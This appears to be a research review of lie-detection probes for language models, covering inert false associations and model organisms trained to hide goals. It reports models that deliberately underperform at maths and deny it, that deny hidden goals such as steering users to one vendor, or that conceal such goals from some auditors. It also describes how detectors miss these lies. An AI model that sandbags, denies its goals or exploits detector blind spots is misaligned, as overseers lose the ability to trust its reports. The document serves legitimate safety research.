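Researchers could narrow this gap by training on fewer documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the false answers typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. A model trained on 500 would often still answer correctly, but an attribute probe might already find the false fact in its activations. If it did, and the model's outputs matched the original model's over a wide set of prompts, the researchers would have created an inert false association of known origin.

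Researchers could track the truth probe's score for the false statement as the number of documents grows. If the score crossed the threshold before any of the model's outputs changed, the probe would be detecting an inert association rather than a belief. If the score and the outputs changed at about the same number of documents, the probe would be measuring something much closer to whether the model uses the false statement.

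## What this means for lie detectors

A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes, and many detectors rely on a probe to identify the belief. If the probe registers an inert false association as a belief, the detector will misclassify answers that the association did not influence.

### Two errors

The two-component example shows how this could happen. The first component is the truth signal the model uses, the second measures association, and the probe gives both a weight of 2. Suppose the link between France and Lyon sets the second component to −2 when the model writes "Paris" and to 2 when it writes "Lyon". The detector reports a lie whenever the probe's score is below zero.

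| Model's answer | What the model is doing | Activation | Probe score | Detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | answering honestly | (1, −2) | −2 | a lie (wrong) |
| Lyon | lying | (−1, 2) | 2 | an honest answer (wrong) |
| Nairobi | lying | (−1, −1) | −4 | a lie (right) |

The detector flags the true and honest answer because it contradicts the association, and passes the lie about Lyon because it agrees with the association.

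A strictly inert association is less likely to cause the second error than the first. A model that has to give a wrong answer will probably give a plausible one, and the association may be why it gives Lyon. In that case the association affects the output on prompts that call for a lie, so it is latent, not inert. An inert association can hide a lie only if something else makes the model answer "Lyon", such as an instruction to do so. Any honest answer about the capital could trigger the first error, and in most uses honest answers greatly outnumber lies.

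No study appears to have traced either error to an association known to be inert. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a false alarm that resembles the first error but has a different cause. A model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A general deception probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a second probe, trained on overt lies, correctly classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the first probe may have reacted to the model telling the truth in a role that called for a lie.

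### How testers decide what counts as a lie

If a decodable truth signal is enough for belief, the answer "Paris" in the first row of the table is a lie, and the detector is right to flag it. On the other two views of belief, flagging it is a false alarm. A detector's measured accuracy therefore depends on which view its testers used to label their examples.

Most testers use a model's behaviour to decide whether it lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. An inert association changes no answers, so it cannot change these labels. "Paris" counts as honest, and if the test set contained such a case, testers would record a detector's flag on it as a mistake.

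This method assumes that a model has the same belief in both settings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case where that assumption may be false. The researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when shown convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false statements were mistakes rather than lies.

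Like Dennett, the same researchers attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, but they allow that an explicit internal representation might also be enough for belief. Their view therefore leaves open whether inert associations are beliefs. If such a representation is enough, and an inert link to Lyon counts as one, the detector would be correct to flag "Paris".

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

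Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- A reasoning judge: another model reads the transcript, including the written reasoning that the tested model produces before its answer, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025: its training data consist of factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. It averages its score over the tokens of an answer.
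- The Did-You-Lie probe: the researcher asks the model whether its last message was a lie, and the probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier: the researcher asks 50 yes–no questions that have nothing to do with the answer, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Cooney and colleagues did not test inert associations, but the detectors' designs suggest how vulnerable each one is to them. The judge's only input is text, so an association that never changes the text cannot mislead it. The unrelated-questions classifier uses only output probabilities, which an inert association hardly changes. The Apollo probe is trained on the same kind of statement under both instructions, so any trace of the association should be about equally strong in both classes and get little weight. The Did-You-Lie probe is applied to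 a token in a later turn, so a trace would affect it only if it reached that token. An ordinary truth probe, trained on true and false statements and then used as a lie detector, is the most vulnerable design.

In the first test, Cooney and colleagues told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie or be honest about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

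The second test used 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. They were of seven types, built from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type has the hidden belief that the user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but it says no when asked whether it knows the user's gender. Another type deliberately makes mistakes in maths questions asked in English and denies doing so.

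To check that the organisms held these beliefs, the researchers discarded any answers whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then tested two of the families on new tasks. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

The table shows median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer.

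| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing. Its threshold was in the wrong place for these models. The researchers had set it so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1%, this accuracy would mean that the probe caught only 5% of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52.

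To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained organisms. These results give no evidence that inert associations caused the failures.

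### Proving a hidden belief is a form of lie detection

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this to how they built the test. They kept only answers whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning.

Researchers need examples of lies to test any lie detector. To show that a false statement is a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and a method that can show this is already a lie detector. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that some existing method can expose. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, 60 of which show in its reasoning, and the detector being tested catches 50 of those 60 and none of the other 40. A test built from the 60 verified lies would give a catch rate of 83%, while the true rate is 50%.

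Cooney and colleagues group the possible evidence of belief into three kinds: the model's behaviour, including what it says in other settings; how it acquired the belief, for instance through training on documents that assume it; and its internals. They consider none of these sufficient by itself. Evidence from internals is particularly risky here because a researcher who used an attribute probe to establish beliefs would label "Lyon" as the model's belief and "Paris" as a lie. A lie detector that made the same mistake would then agree with the label and look accurate.

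The researchers surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A model trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password may have learned to produce those answers without representing them as false. Good and bad lie detection results on such models are therefore equally hard to interpret.

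Proving that a belief is *absent* is no easier. Cooney and colleagues hope that detectors will eventually support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself to another computer". But a probe might flag a model only because of a leftover association with that goal. Auditors would then have to show that the association is inert, which no finite set of prompts can fully establish. The researchers think such claims are well out of reach of current methods. They find it more plausible that detectors will be one of several tools in an audit, where an inert association would take up investigators' time but would not decide the outcome.

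### Larger probes on the same organisms

A later study, *Telling FIBS* (2026), reports much better results on some of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of truthful and false statements. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without knowing what each model believes. They then tested whether the probes also detect lies that nobody could identify from the transcript.

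They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if any of three conditions holds:

- the context contains clear evidence for the statement;
- the model asserts it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it;
- the model could not have done well on its training data without taking the statement to be true.

An inert link between France and Lyon meets none of these criteria. No text in the prompt supports it, the model outputs "Paris" under neutral questioning, and a model can predict sentences about France and Lyon without taking Lyon to be the capital. By this standard, a lie detector that flags the answer "Paris" is raising a false alarm.

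One of their tests uses the second condition. The researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a note that the answer key marked a different option as correct, and kept the cases in which the model switched without mentioning the key in its answer. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "yes". The probe had to distinguish false "yes" answers from true ones. The largest probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers on all models except the two with the fewest active parameters.

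The hidden-goal test used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one new one. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal and about other organisms' goals, and kept the answers in which it denied having the goal. A denial of its own goal counted as a lie if its reasoning revealed the goal. They then removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

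The largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. The linear probes read one token at each of several layers, and the researchers averaged their outputs. Self-report uses no probe and measures how much more probability the model assigns to an admission than to a denial when someone asks whether it was truthful.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | Largest probe, AUROC | Linear probes, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the largest probe catches at 2% false alarms |
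|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one GPU provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids helping to harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% |
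| Underperforms in maths | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5% |

On five of the eight organisms, the largest probe had an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. Cooney and colleagues report a median of only 75% for their best probe, but the two studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because a strict threshold still misses most lies (the median catch rate in the last column is 40%). The linear probes had nearly the same median AUROC (90%, compared with 91%), so probe size explains little of the success.

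In a closer comparison on the seven shared organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in and did not add a question. Their largest probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. But the reasoning in these transcripts states the hidden goal, so the denial contradicts earlier text, and their probe had learned from such contradictions. This result is therefore weaker evidence that their probe can detect a belief the text does not reveal.

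The strong performance of self-report matters for the Lyon case because self-report depends only on output probabilities, so an association that leaves them unchanged cannot affect it. On these organisms, users could have avoided errors from inert associations with little loss of performance by choosing self-report. Its weakness is that it depends on how readily a model produces an admission. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, its answers falsely confirmed them in 17.5% to 20% of cases. The rate for two Qwen models was at most 2.5%.

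### A failure that might be a missing belief

The maths organism passed Cooney and colleagues' belief check more clearly than the gender organisms did, yet its lies were the hardest for the probes to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probes may be right, because the model may not believe that it underperforms at the moment it denies doing so. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms state directly what they do or know.

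The researchers offer two pieces of evidence. First, an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worse on this organism than on any other, catching only 6% of the lies at a 2% false alarm rate. Second, when the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour (a maths question with the organism's own answer) before the denial, the largest probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

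The first result is weak evidence about belief. The oracle reads many of the same activations as the probe, so both would miss a belief that the model encodes in an unusual form. The second result may have occurred without any change in the model's belief. The added example puts a botched answer into the transcript, so the denial now contradicts visible text, and the probe learned to detect that kind of contradiction.

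If researchers explain each missed lie by saying that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe. They could also excuse a false alarm on "Paris" by saying that the model really believed the answer was Lyon. To prevent this, they need to choose a test for belief before they see the probe's readings. For the maths organism, they could check whether the denied behaviour affects its choices in the same conversation, for example whether it declines to recommend itself as a maths tutor.

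### One denial, two customers

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism so that the same denial would be a lie in one setting and honest in another. If the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model responds to questions about graphics processors by steering the user towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them out. If the user is described as being on the free tier, the model behaves normally. It denied having a hidden goal in both settings. On held-out questions, it recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise users and to none of the 159 free users.

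The largest probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise users and 2% of those to free users. The weights were the same and the prompts differed in a single line, so the probe was evidently not detecting the mere presence of the goal in the weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal.

This result comes closest, among these studies, to testing a lie detector on idle content. For free users, the goal has no effect on the model's recommendations, and the detector almost never flags it. But the result bears on inert associations only by analogy, because nobody checked whether a probe could still decode the goal from the free-tier activations. Some trace of the goal may remain, since denials of the Bird Labs goal to free users scored higher than honest denials of other goals about 75% of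 the time, though the topic of the questions could also explain this.

The result also shows a limit of audits. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would find no lie because, on this account, the model would not be lying in those conversations.

### Default belief and role-play

Role-play raises the question of whose beliefs a lie detector should judge statements against. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to play a historical character barely changed a truth probe's readings. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant character expresses consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the character being played would sincerely say it. The paper justifies this choice on safety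 grounds, since users see the same false content whatever the reason for it.

The researchers established the model's default belief by asking each question five times under a plain assistant prompt, and they dropped questions that the model answered wrongly. The model's belief is therefore true in every remaining case, so their data cannot distinguish a detector of belief from a detector of truth.

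The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half of them as the ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt.

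They also built tests in which false answers, rather than true ones, have a property that usually accompanies truth. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model assigns them a higher probability than correct ones. In the compliance test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe ranks every truthful answer above every false one and 0 means the reverse.

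| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe adapted to conversations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes did worse than chance when the prompts were the same. The adapted truth probe remained accurate, and its scores did not simply follow the model's probabilities. This is mildly reassuring evidence that the probe does not just detect associations, although the test varied probability within a conversation, not the strength of a stored link. All three older probes usually gave the wrong sum a higher truthfulness score when it had the right brackets.

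The researchers trained their own linear probe on affirmative and negated facts, and on questions that come with an instruction to give the wrong answer but are still labeled according to the truth. Its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confusions. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, though there may be other confusions that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on the special tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

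The same remedy could work for association, which also accompanies truth in most training data. Developers could add strongly associated false statements that the model reliably rejects, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and weakly associated true statements. A probe that relied heavily on association would then make errors in training. This would reduce the risk from associations in general, but a particular trace could still lie partly along the truth direction.

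In the Lyon case, the assistant says "Paris" every time, so "Paris" is its default belief and an honest answer, and a lie detector that flags it is wrong. Default belief is a less clear test for hidden goals. A model organism that always denies its goal under a plain assistant prompt would pass the five-question check, and its denial would count as its default belief. Researchers can call the denial a lie only if they already know that training gave the model a reason to conceal the goal.

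### How rare lies magnify false alarms

When lies are rare, even a small number of false alarms can outnumber the lies a detector catches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play dataset at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold from single-token scores, although the probe judges an answer by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

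Suppose that this detector monitors 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. It catches 73 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest answers, which is 99. Of the 172 flags, 73 are right, or 42%. In general, if π is the share of answers that are lies, r the share of lies caught and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

If inert associations caused the detector to flag a further 0.5% of honest answers, the number of false flags would rise from 99 to about 149, and only 33% of all flags would be right. The 0.5% rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The developers would still expect 1% false alarms, because they set the threshold on data without such associations.

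| Lies per 10,000 answers | Flags that are right | With a further 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89% | 84% |
| 100 | 42% | 33% |
| 10 | 7% | 5% |

If associations also matched 10 of the 100 lies and so hid them from the detector, the detector would catch 63, and the 33% would fall to 30%.

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common lies are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against fraudulent calls. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, 47.6% of its interventions are right when one call in a hundred is an attack, but only 8.3% are right when one in a thousand is. A probe with a high AUROC can also still catch few lies at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false alarm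 rate.

False alarms from an inert association would also be harder to filter out than random ones. Rephrasing the question will often clear a flag caused by noise. But a link between France and Lyon is present at every mention of France, so the detector may flag "Paris" in every phrasing, and the consistency would look like confirmation. To expose the error, a reviewer would have to remove the association and check whether the flag disappears while the model's answers stay the same.

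A detector's errors matter more when developers use it in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies two such uses. In one, the detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, so a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time. In the other, a flagged answer receives the same penalty whether or not it is a lie. If a model's link to Lyon triggered that detector, the model would lose reward for correctly answering "Paris", and enough of these penalties could teach it to answer "Lyon".
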